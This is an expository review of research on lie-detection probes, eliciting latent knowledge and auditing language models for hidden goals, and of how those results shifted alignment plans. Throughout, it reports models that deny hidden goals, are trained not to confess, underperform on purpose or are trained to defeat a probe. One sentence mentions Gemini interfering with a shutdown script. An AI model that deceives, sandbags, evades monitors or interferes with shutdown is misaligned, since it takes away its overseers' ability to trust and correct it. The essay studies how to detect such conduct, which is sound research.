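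To score a response, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's readings for the replies "Yes" and "No". They first tried this on agents that secretly carried out a second task while doing an ordinary one. On two collections of such tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The strongest language models monitoring the agents' actions scored slightly lower, at 0.977 and 0.976. The probes' performance was still improving when the training data ran out. These are the best results so far for large models doing realistic work, but the agents were instructed to carry out the secret task, so they were not deceiving anyone on their own initiative.

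The harder test used eight models that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. A model that has the goal and one that doesn't can give the same denial, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which is lying. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with a gender secret. Overall, the model's own leaning towards "Yes" or "No" on the added question did about as well. The probe did clearly better than the earlier probes on much the same models, even though the training data contained hardly any lies of this kind.

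The probe scored lowest, at 0.63, on a model trained to do badly at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was probably right, because the model may not have believed it had this habit. When they put an example of the habit in the conversation, the score rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible and they support it with other tests, but one could excuse almost any failure by saying the model didn't believe what its developers thought it did. Without an independent way to establish what the model believed, it's hard to tell whether the probe or the label was wrong.

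Another model promoted a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but only to business customers. With those customers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt described a user on the free plan, the probe caught 2% of the same denials. The model behaves normally with free-plan users, and it may not represent itself as having the goal then. An auditor who questioned the model as an ordinary user could therefore miss a goal that the probe would detect if the prompt described a business customer.

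### Lies about what a model knows

A model that knows more than its overseers could claim not to know something. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses, includes cases where models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they have answered correctly elsewhere.

Probes trained on other kinds of lies do worse than chance on this set. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.14 for an ordinary linear probe trained that way on the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, compared with about 0.94 for a probe trained on this set of lies. The model's activations contained the information needed to detect these lies, but the first probe had learned a pattern from the other lies that usually made it rate these lies as more honest than truthful responses.

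Even the 0.94 could be misleading. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) noticed that 125 of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies in this set are denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without looking inside the model, gives an AUROC of 0.916. They therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", of which Llama gave 78 false and 112 honest ones.

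Al Zami and colleagues looked for a direction in model activations that represents knowledge, without using any lies. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, put the same denial of knowledge after each, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. The direction separated false denials from identical honest ones in two models, and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth. This is modest evidence that a model's activations can reveal whether it knows an answer even when it denies knowing. An overseer could use such a direction to detect that the model knows the answer, but not to find out what the answer is.

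### How many alarms would be correct

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs when false alarms have to be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns and 18.9% when it flagged 1%. In Al Zami and colleagues' main comparison, none of six detectors caught half of the lies on any model when the threshold flagged 1% of honest answers. *AgentDecept* also replayed transcripts from Gemini through another model and probed that second model. The probe could therefore detect that a transcript looked deceptive, but it had no access to what Gemini was computing when it wrote the transcript.

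A false-alarm rate of 1% is itself high if deception is rare. If p is the share of cases that are deceptive, d the share of those that the probe catches and f the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are correct = d p / (d p + f (1 − p)).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a probe catches 95% of deceptive cases, has a 1% false-alarm rate, and monitors a million cases, of which 1 in 10,000 is deceptive.

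| | Cases | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct. For half of them to be correct, the probe would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 honest cases. Researchers would need a very large test to measure such a low rate, since 5,000 honest conversations would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

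The probe would still be useful for choosing which cases to review. Reviewers would read about 1% of the cases and find 95% of the deception. If they added a second detector with the same error rates and independent errors, about 47% of the cases flagged by both would be deceptive. But the errors would not be independent if both detectors flagged fiction as deception, because they would raise false alarms on the same stories.

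Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they add one more signal to an audit, from a strong hope, that they support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that it doesn't think it has a certain goal. Current probes are good enough for the weak hope in many settings but far from good enough for the strong one. This is because an overseer who sees no alarm has to know how often the probe misses the kind of deception that matters, and the rates above vary greatly between kinds. Training pressure can also degrade probes, so even a well-measured rate may not stay accurate.

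### Knowledge beyond the overseers

Researchers knew the correct answer in every scored test above. Mallen and colleagues explain that they had little choice, because they couldn't check the probe's output on questions that human experts can't answer. Their hard questions were harder than the probe's training questions, but people could still answer them, so the test can't show whether the probe tracks the truth or what informed people believe.

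Hollinsworth and colleagues came somewhat closer to the real problem by imagining overseers who lack the relevant knowledge. Models developed in China sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and a monitor built on another such model might not flag them. On all but the smallest model tested, probes separated the most deceptive answers from fully truthful ones with AUROCs of at least 0.98. The researchers could check this only because the facts are well documented elsewhere, and the models had presumably encountered them in training.

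It is therefore still unknown whether any probe tracks the truth rather than informed human opinion when the model is right and people are wrong. Researchers could test this by recording a probe's readings on questions that nobody can answer yet, such as the outcome of a future experiment, and scoring them once the answers are known. None of these studies did this. The test would be slow, and it would cover only the case where the model has no reason to hide its conclusion.

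## Whether internals reveal more than asking the model

To use a probe, an overseer needs access to a model's activations, labelled examples, and a way to check that the probe still works on new kinds of input. Asking the model a question requires none of this. Reading internals is therefore worth the extra work only where it reveals something that asking a question, taking a second sample or training the model to be honest would not. If a better question works just as well, developers have less reason to build ELK's reporter and more reason to train the model to answer honestly.

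Activations always contain at least as much information as the answer, because the model computes the answer from them. For a yes-or-no question the steps are

activations → margin → answer,

where the margin is the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", and a positive margin produces "Yes". Each step can lose information but can't add any. A probe that beats the model's answers therefore shows that something got lost, but not where or why. In a talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, a 2023 study of such disagreements, the speaker described a typical case in which a model is 70% accurate and a probe on its activations is 75% accurate. It is tempting to conclude that the model knows the truth in the other 5% of cases and intends to deceive, and the study set out to test that reading.

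### Facts that a model ranks correctly but doesn't say

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the first precise definition of hidden knowledge. They take a question, collect many plausible answers, and pair each correct answer with each incorrect one. A scoring method's knowledge of the question is

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its internals has a higher average K than every score computed from its outputs. The three output scores tested were the probability that the model produces the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe. The table shows Gemma 2 9B's scores for the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus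 that shares part of its name with a BMW engine.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
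| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe's K exceeded the best output score's by 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test on Qwen3 32B, the gap was 12.5%. P(True) was the best output score in every setting, and Llama's gap would have been much larger without it. The researchers trained the probe on labelled answers, while P(True) needs no training, so part of the gap may come from that training.

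On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts, so sampling again would not help. But the researchers had to add the correct answer to the list, which an overseer who didn't know the answer couldn't do. When the probe chose among answers the models had produced, it was right 23.7% of the time on average, compared with 22.0% for a majority vote over the same answers and 21.2% for the models' default answers. This comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest alternative to the probe.

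### A model that always answers yes

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) looked for the step at which the information disappears. Language models were given a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit. The smallest model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "Yes" every time. A probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on types of argument the probe had not seen.

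Much of the knowledge that seemed hidden was already in the model's output, where the margin for "Yes" over "No" had an AUROC of 0.887. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, but it was positive for all conclusions, so the model answered "Yes" every time. If the margin were 3.5 for a valid conclusion and 2.4 for an invalid one, for example, subtracting a constant of about 2.9 would make only the second negative, and both answers would be correct. This correction raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost exactly the same effect. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%.

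| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy after correcting the margin | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's lead over the margin shrank from about 0.08 to about 0.01 as the models grew. The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's mainly because 113 of them contained neither "Yes" nor "No".

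Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be uninformative. Its knowledge is miscalibrated if the margin ranks the cases well but sits on the wrong side of zero. It is concealed if a probe finds the verdict but the margin doesn't reflect it. If neither does well, there is nothing for the probe to find. On a second task, the smallest model had to judge where an ant ends up after a series of moves. For long paths, both AUROCs were close to chance, at 0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the margin. For short paths they were 0.70 and 0.59, a larger gap than on the logic task. The probe's advantage may matter most when a model has done only part of the calculation.

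They also warn about studies in which models write free-form answers. When they asked models to write their own conclusions, a classifier using ten visible features, such as the answer's length and format, matched or beat the probes. Most of the failures were fragments, which anyone reading the answers could see.

None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, and nobody had trained them to hide anything. The results explain why a model might fail to express something it has computed, but not what happens when training rewards it for withholding it.

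### How the baseline affects the result

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took the average difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect answers to fifty questions, and used this direction to pick answers to multiple-choice questions. On school science questions, Qwen 2.5 7B was 48% accurate by the standard output score and 80% accurate by the direction. The output score was the probability of each answer's words, adjusted for length. It is a weak way to ask the model, because the options never appear together in the prompt and a correct answer with unusual wording scores badly.

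A stronger way to ask would be to list the options as A, B, C and D and see which letter the model gives the highest probability. Armstrong and colleagues measured the gain against word probabilities, so their result doesn't show that the activations contain knowledge that a better question wouldn't elicit.

The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, where a direction fitted to fifty of the benchmark's questions improved accuracy by 38 to 52 points over word probabilities. A direction fitted to science questions improved it by only 5 to 13 points in the three smaller models. The larger gains call for caution because fifty examples might teach a direction what the benchmark's correct answers tend to look like, as well as which answers the model represents as true. The science direction also didn't help choose among five answers that a model had written to trivia questions, where accuracy went from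 36.0% to 35.3%.

Studies of predicting a model's errors used stronger baselines and found smaller gains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) first combined several signals from the output, then added the activations. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a fixed database, this raised the AUROC by 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama, though the baseline was already nearly perfect. On multiple-choice questions, it rose by 0.029 and 0.060. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations from early in a model's reasoning add little beyond question difficulty in predicting which questions the model will get right. Those activations could still separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. The gap in *Inside-Out* is also within questions, since K only compares answers to the same question.

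### When the model withholds the answer

The case for reading internals is stronger when a model gives wrong answers on purpose. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, borrowed a method from criminal investigation, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto gave models a question with several options and recorded the activations x_j at the end of each option. The method uses questions the model has answered correctly when it had no reason to conceal anything, and computes

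w = average of (x for the correct option − mean x of the wrong options).

On a new question, the option with the highest x_j·w counts as the one the model recognises. Ten known questions were enough to find a good direction w.

Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to give answers they knew were wrong. The readout recovered the concealed answer 70 to 87% of the time, compared with 28 to 40% on questions the models could not answer. It also worked on models that had learned to underperform. One of these, made by other researchers, answers questions about hazardous knowledge correctly only if the prompt contains a password. When the prompt lacked the password, the readout found the right answer 93% of the time.

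The harder task is to tell whether a model that gives a wrong answer is hiding the right one or lacks the knowledge to give it. The table gives AUROCs for detectors that use the activations, the model's outputs, or both.

| Model | Activations | Outputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly only after a trigger | 0.718 | 0.645 | not reported |
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken (training disrupts hazardous answers) | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

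Detection from outputs works well in the last two rows because those models give their wrong answers with low confidence. Dingeto found that when a model conceals confidently, detection from outputs falls towards chance but detection from activations stays accurate. This is the clearest evidence that internals can contain information that the answers don't.

The detector needs a copy of the model from before it learned to conceal. An auditor with that copy could ask it the question, but its answer wouldn't show whether the later model still has the knowledge. The readout can help determine that. After Dingeto used an unlearning method to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 9B, recognition fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never known. A developer could use the activations to tell whether dangerous knowledge is gone or only hidden when the model's answers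 look the same either way.

An important exception is a model that Dingeto trained to underperform and to defeat the readout at the same time. Its recognition fell to the level seen on questions it didn't know, although it could still answer correctly after its trigger. Like the probe in *Inside-Out*, the method also needs a list of candidate answers.

### Asking a model whether it lied

Asking a model directly whether it has lied works surprisingly often. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers compared honesty and lie-detection methods in five settings where models make statements they believe to be false. According to the summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, simple methods worked best. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Showing a model its own statement and asking whether it was a lie detected lies with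 AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88, even for models trained to lie.

These models had learned to lie about something, but apparently not to keep up the lie when asked about it separately. A model with a consistent plan to deceive would presumably also deny lying. The result is encouraging about the models that current methods produce, but less informative about the ones ELK was meant for.

Censored LLMs provide a test of dishonesty that researchers didn't implant. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that asking the censored model to classify its own response was a strong way to detect falsehoods. Probes were also effective and used less compute, because the questioning methods often require the model to write a long reply. General honesty training slightly improved self-classification in one Qwen model but not in another. Hollinsworth and colleagues found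 a similar result in models with hidden goals, where measuring how strongly the model favoured "Yes" or "No" worked about as well as their probe.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that models trained specifically to answer "did you lie?" barely beat untrained ones on new kinds of lies. They also found that larger models with only a prompt often beat the trained ones, so a developer may do better to prompt a larger model than to train a smaller one.

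The questioner can also be a different model. In a lie-detection contest run by EleutherAI, a trusted model read the suspect model's transcripts and used its own knowledge to judge what the suspect knew. It could also take account of context, which probes could not. Each of the five linear probes in the contest generally rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. But a trusted model that relies on its own knowledge will struggle with a suspect that knows more than it does. FAR.AI's deception team argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that monitoring outputs has structural limits and that using internals is more promising. The argument is strongest for suspects that know more than the trusted model, but nobody has yet compared the two approaches on such suspects.

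### An auditor with access to internals

An overseer often doesn't know what to ask about. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI agent could discover a model's hidden behaviour without any hint. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The stronger method, KTO, explicitly penalised confessions.

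The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It chatted with each target, used whatever extra tool it had, and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Starting the target's replies for it, with a helper model writing the openings | 51.6% |
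| Having the target write a user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Having the target continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |

The three best tools need no access to internals. The five tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training.

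The tools sometimes found the right evidence. In one set of runs on a model that was hostile to AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. With two of the helper-based tools it succeeded 15 times. In other cases the agent saw relevant features but didn't work out what they meant. Steering towards honesty made targets report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those.

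These results are better evidence about searching with internals than about probing, because none of the tools was a probe trained for a known kind of deception. Three of them also read activations on 50 general prompts, so they had little chance of finding a behaviour that appears only when the user works at Anthropic. None of the internal tools found that behaviour, but when the target was made to write users' messages, it produced users who claimed to work there. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence. The agent also used ordinary tools poorly until a helper did part of the work, and it left raw text completion unused in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

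Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier auditing game with the opposite result, in which access to outputs was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. An auditor can see flattery in a model's answers, but a model that hides an ability only gives wrong answers, which look like those of a model that lacks the ability.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how well the model is questioned. Probes easily beat word probabilities, but their lead over P(True) is smaller, and in the larger models on the logic task they barely beat the margin. Probes also get labelled examples, so a fair comparison should give the questioned model some too. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, four examples removed most of the gap.

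How much internals reveal also depends on why the model doesn't give the right answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by about 3 percentage points at most over features of the prompt. It notes that refusing to answer is the model's own decision, so something in the activations has to produce it, while correctness also depends on the world, which the model may not represent at all. When a model is simply wrong, there is often nothing more for a probe to read, but a model that withholds an answer has usually distinguished what it says from what it could have said, and a probe can look for that distinction.

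Questions and probes also fail for different reasons. A model can learn to lie when questioned, and training can change the activations a probe reads. Using both makes sense as long as the training that defeats one leaves the other intact. Dingeto's results with combined detectors support this for models that weren't trying to evade the probe. In *AuditBench*, however, training models not to confess also made the internal tools less useful to the agent.

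### Results that would favour each plan

Extracting latent knowledge from a model's internals would look worthwhile if a probe recovered answers the model withholds better than the best available questions did, with both methods given the same labelled examples. That advantage would also have to hold in larger models. In Villuri and colleagues' tests it shrank as models got larger, but those models had no incentive to withhold answers.

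The most useful comparison for honesty training would start with a password-locked model. Researchers could train a copy to be honest on subjects unrelated to the locked ones, then ask it the locked questions without the password. If it gave the answers that a probe can read from the original model, the probe would add little. As a control, they should give the same training to a model that has really lost the knowledge. If that model also began to answer correctly, the training would be reteaching the facts instead of eliciting them.

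Using interpretability for oversight requires different evidence, because the aim is to find problems that nobody thought to ask about. An investigator with access to a model's internals would have to find more hidden behaviours than an equally capable investigator that spent the same effort asking questions. The best place to test this would be the hardest group in *AuditBench*, models that learned their hidden behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. In that group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points, whether or not it used internals.

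## How much of the change in plans this evidence caused

Alignment researchers revised several plans while the experiments on internal representations were coming out, but the timing alone doesn't show that the experiments caused the revisions. The best evidence is what people wrote about their own changes of mind, so the table includes only changes that people recorded themselves. One of the fullest accounts is a review of CCS that an Alignment Forum member posted in January 2024 under Burns's *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge…" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022).

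| Date | Result | Stated change of view | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Counterexamples to each proposed way of training an honest reporter | Turned to explaining why a model makes its predictions | ARC |
| Late 2022 | CCS classifies statements without labels | Had expected it to fail; became more convinced that simple methods are worth trying | Alignment Forum reviewer |
| 2023 | Linear probes read the Othello board | Had been sceptical of probing; was pleasantly surprised | Nanda |
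| 2023–24 | Probes recover places and dates from Llama 2 | Replaced "literal world models" with "the basic ingredients of a world model" | Gurnee and Tegmark |
| December 2023 | CCS probes follow a random word or a character's opinion | Put 70% on related methods not being directly helpful | Five Google DeepMind researchers |
| January 2024 | Follow-up studies of CCS | No longer found the basic method particularly promising | Alignment Forum reviewer |
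| After 2023 | Probes detect deliberately implanted bad behaviour | Thought he had been too dismissive of auditing for deception | Segerie |
| 2025 | Sparse autoencoders disappoint and simple probes do well | Gave up complete reverse-engineering as the main aim | Nanda and his team |

Only ARC and Nanda's team recorded a change in their main line of work. ARC was responding to theoretical arguments, and Nanda's team mostly to work on sparse autoencoders, so neither change came from the discovery of world models. The other entries are about beliefs, and several record surprise at how well simple probes worked.

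Some of these accounts are more reliable than others. The reviewer described their late-2022 reaction more than a year later, when they already knew how the follow-up studies had turned out. Gurnee and Tegmark's new wording could reflect a change of mind, or just a request from the journal or conference that published their work.

### The first reactions to CCS

CCS is the best-documented case. According to the 2024 review, OpenAI's alignment team was "very excited" about the paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and one of its best-known pessimists, called it "Very Dignified Work!" The claim about OpenAI is second-hand and doesn't establish whether the team changed any of its plans. Yudkowsky's praise doesn't necessarily mean he expected the work to succeed, because in an April 2022 essay he had used "dignity" to mean improving humanity's odds of surviving AI, which he thought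 were very low.

Readers' comments under Burns's post at the time are better evidence of what impressed them. One wrote that Burns's section on scaling up to superhuman models was making them more optimistic. Another needed the paper's appendix and a friend's help to understand the experiment, but still found the research direction promising because most of Burns's argument didn't depend on it. Both readers seem to have responded more to the argument than to the data.

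Christiano was less surprised by the data than Burns. He expected models to have simple internal features close to what they were about to output, so he thought it unremarkable that CCS could compete with zero-shot answers. Burns had expected to need labels to find such features. Christiano also said CCS covered about half of the distance from zero-shot answers to a supervised probe, although it was about a quarter based on the paper's averages for its five main models. One blogger found the average gain of four percentage points underwhelming.

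### How the enthusiasm faded

In March 2023 Roger wrote in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that people had often got "a bit carried away" with the CCS results, though he still called the research direction interesting and promising. Some of the misreading came from the CCS paper. Its first figure showed the probabilities that CCS assigned to answers from the training data, but the caption left out where the answers came from. On new examples, Roger found a cluster of undecided answers around 0.5. The CCS team replied that they had forgotten to specify that the figure used training data and had already corrected the conference version.

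Roger also found that CCS's accuracy depended on the format of the text. In the original experiments, the answer always came last. When he added a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, while a supervised probe was unaffected. CCS worked better on activations from eight layers earlier. This would have surprised anyone who thought CCS was a general method for classifying text as true or false.

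By December 2023, five of the DeepMind researchers who had run the Banana and Shed tests thought there was a 70% chance that the whole family of label-free consistency methods would not be directly helpful, according to a poll in *Discussion: Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023). They were more confident in their negative view of CCS itself.

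In an Alignment Forum review a month later, the reviewer argued that CCS often found some other prominent feature, that its results depended heavily on the prompt, and that most of the success credited to the loss came from the contrast pairs. The reviewer guessed that language models have no single truth direction and that linear probes therefore wouldn't solve the worst-case problem ARC had posed, but thought they might still work in average cases. The reviewer credited Burns with doing experiments when others were sceptical, and encouraged more research. In late 2022 the reviewer had become more convinced that simple methods are worth trying, and still thought so after losing confidence in CCS.

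In this case the evidence probably changed people's minds. The critics based their conclusions on experimental results that had already come out. Two other possible causes came too late to explain the change: OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and Nanda's team spent much of that year finding out that sparse autoencoders didn't do what it had hoped.

### Why so many people had liked it

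The review started a discussion of how CCS had become so popular. One participant argued that many people had "dramatically overrated" the results because they misunderstood what the experiments did and why the method worked, and expected it to work in many cases where it doesn't. This participant thought well of Burns's ideas but believed they had spread much further because the results looked better than they were. Another agreed that people had overrated the results, but no more than other work that "went viral" in the same community. Someone accepted this in a further reply and added that the misconceptions about CCS had lasted longer, probably because the ideas behind it had held up.

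AI safety researcher Scott Emmons, who had earlier published his own analysis of the contrast pairs, suggested three reasons for the popularity of CCS. First, it came out when the ELK report was still new and exciting. Second, interpretability was arguably the leading research direction in alignment, and both Anthropic and Redwood Research had committed heavily to it. Third, CCS expressed truth mathematically and was clearly explained, which appealed to a community devoted to human rationality. In a reply on the Alignment Forum, Ryan Greenblatt objected to calling CCS interpretability. He preferred "model internals research", because researchers can train a probe to separate true from false without learning anything else about the model.

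Emmons offered these reasons as speculation, but the last has some independent support. A later reader of his analysis recalled being excited by the idea of defining truth through its logical properties and finding some "mystique" in the loss function. That reader then learned that a standard statistical method did about as well on the same contrast pairs. Greenblatt's objection doesn't weaken Emmons's point about interpretability much, since readers could have been excited about CCS as interpretability even if that label was wrong.

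All three of Emmons's reasons concern what the audience already wanted, so if he is right, the popularity of CCS is a poor measure of how much its results persuaded anyone. At least 18 later posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum linked to Burns's post, 11 of them by the end of April 2023, before most of the critical studies came out. These links show early attention, but they are also a poor measure of persuasion, since some come from newsletters and lists of popular posts.

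### Disappointing tools and readable reasoning

The failures of sparse autoencoders explain Google DeepMind's move away from trying to fully understand networks better than the evidence about world models does. Nanda had taken the Othello result as support for the idea that networks are orderly enough to understand, so it gave him no reason to abandon that goal. His team later cited the failures of sparse autoencoders as one of its reasons for the change.

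Lack of time was another reason for the change in plans. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Nanda thought the obstacles to deep understanding were too great to overcome before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level or superhuman systems. Someone who expected such systems to be decades away could accept all of Nanda's evidence and still aim for full understanding.

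Researchers also had less need to study a model's internals once they could read its reasoning. Nanda told Wiblin it was "kind of wild" that models now reason in English and that their reasoning is often informative. He said that reading Gemini's reasoning and varying the prompt had been enough to explain why it interfered with a shutdown script, and called this "slightly embarrassing" for the more elaborate techniques. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists reading a model's reasoning among the methods to try first.

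Nanda doesn't think written reasoning is always faithful. He co-wrote a study in which models compared two things, such as the atomic numbers of magnesium and aluminium, and sometimes gave contradictory answers when the order was reversed. The models supported each answer with selective arguments and never mentioned the order. He argues that faithfulness is too high a standard, and that overseers should ask whether a model could sabotage their work without revealing the plan in its reasoning. He also considers monitoring written reasoning very fragile, since training could make the reasoning uninformative. Such monitoring is therefore a reason to rely less on models' internals for now, but it doesn't make them permanently unnecessary.

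### Training methods, jobs and money

Progress in ordinary training could have had a similar effect. When Anthropic compared honesty methods in 2025, simple fine-tuning was among the most effective. That makes finding a truth direction less urgent for a developer who mainly wants honest answers, but it's harder to show that such results caused anyone to change plans.

Burns had a reason to move from CCS to weak-to-strong training before the critical studies of CCS appeared. In his 2022 post, he wrote that the lack of good ways to test whether a method recovers superhuman knowledge was holding back progress, and that he was actively thinking about this. The weak-to-strong experiments, in which a small model supervises a large one, were an attempt to build such a test. They also kept his assumption that the large model already has the relevant knowledge. The criticism of CCS may have encouraged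 him to change methods, but it doesn't seem necessary to explain the change.

Researchers who change jobs can also bring a plan to a new organisation without any new evidence. Burns moved from Berkeley to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team working on superhuman systems, also moved to Anthropic. Both co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's project on training models without human labels, as did Samuel Marks, who had co-written *The Geometry of Truth*. Anthropic's interest in label-free training could therefore reflect the people it hired as much as the experimental results. The experiments may also have influenced the hiring, since CCS was Burns's best-known work when he joined OpenAI, but only an account from someone involved could establish that.

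ARC offered prizes for ELK proposals in January 2022, months before the Othello and CCS papers. According to Emmons, Anthropic and Redwood had already invested heavily in interpretability when CCS appeared. These commitments can't have been a response to the 2022 experiments, although later results may have helped sustain them.

Calls for proposals can also be misleading, because a funder that lists probing among its topics considers it worth funding, but the list doesn't show which result persuaded the funder, or whether any did. Surveys of researchers have a similar limit unless the same people answer before and after a result and explain what changed their minds. Otherwise, a rise in support for probes could come from new researchers entering the field.

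Published descriptions of research agendas usually explain why the work is worth doing now, rather than why plans changed. In *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the entry on pragmatic interpretability justifies the work by its immediate use in monitoring and control, such as detecting hidden goals. This reason would hold whether or not networks contain world models, as long as the probes work. The entry also groups together people as different as Nanda, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers, so it is a poor guide to who changed their mind.

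### Beliefs, projects and justifications

The evidence had its clearest effect on what people believed. Nanda, Segerie and the Alignment Forum reviewer all wrote that simple probes had worked better than they expected. Later experiments lowered hopes of finding a model's beliefs with a single unsupervised search. These changes went in opposite directions, which is some reason to trust them, because people looking only for support would be less likely to report disappointments.

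The evidence had a narrower effect on what people worked on. CCS directly inspired studies by Roger, Emmons, Farquhar and others, most of which would make little sense without it. Developers now use probes to monitor their models, probably in part because earlier probes succeeded. However, the successes most relevant to developers were probes that detected harmful requests or bad behaviour, and these did not depend on evidence that models internally represent a map or a game board. Two of the larger changes of direction, ARC's and Nanda's, had other main causes.

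Much of the remaining influence seems to have been to support plans people already had. ARC's report assumed a world model before the Othello network provided an example of one. Burns's reasons for expecting a simple truth feature also predated the 2022 experiments. He cited word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen", and image models whose categories a linear probe could separate. The Alignment Forum reviewer pointed out that researchers had used linear probes to interpret image models as early as 2017. The newer experiments extended this evidence to game boards, places and truth, and gave advocates better examples, but most of the plans would probably have existed without them.

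In his history of interpretability, Amodei credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand a whole network, when the conventional wisdom was that this was impossible. He warns that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic inevitably colours his account. Most of the changes in the table also reflect a limited view, because they come from a small group of people who write on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong or give interviews to people who read them. That community encourages people to announce when they change their minds, whereas academic papers rarely include such announcements and company researchers may change plans without publishing why. The most important example is OpenAI's reported excitement about CCS, because the team had the resources to act on it, but the review doesn't describe what the team did in response.
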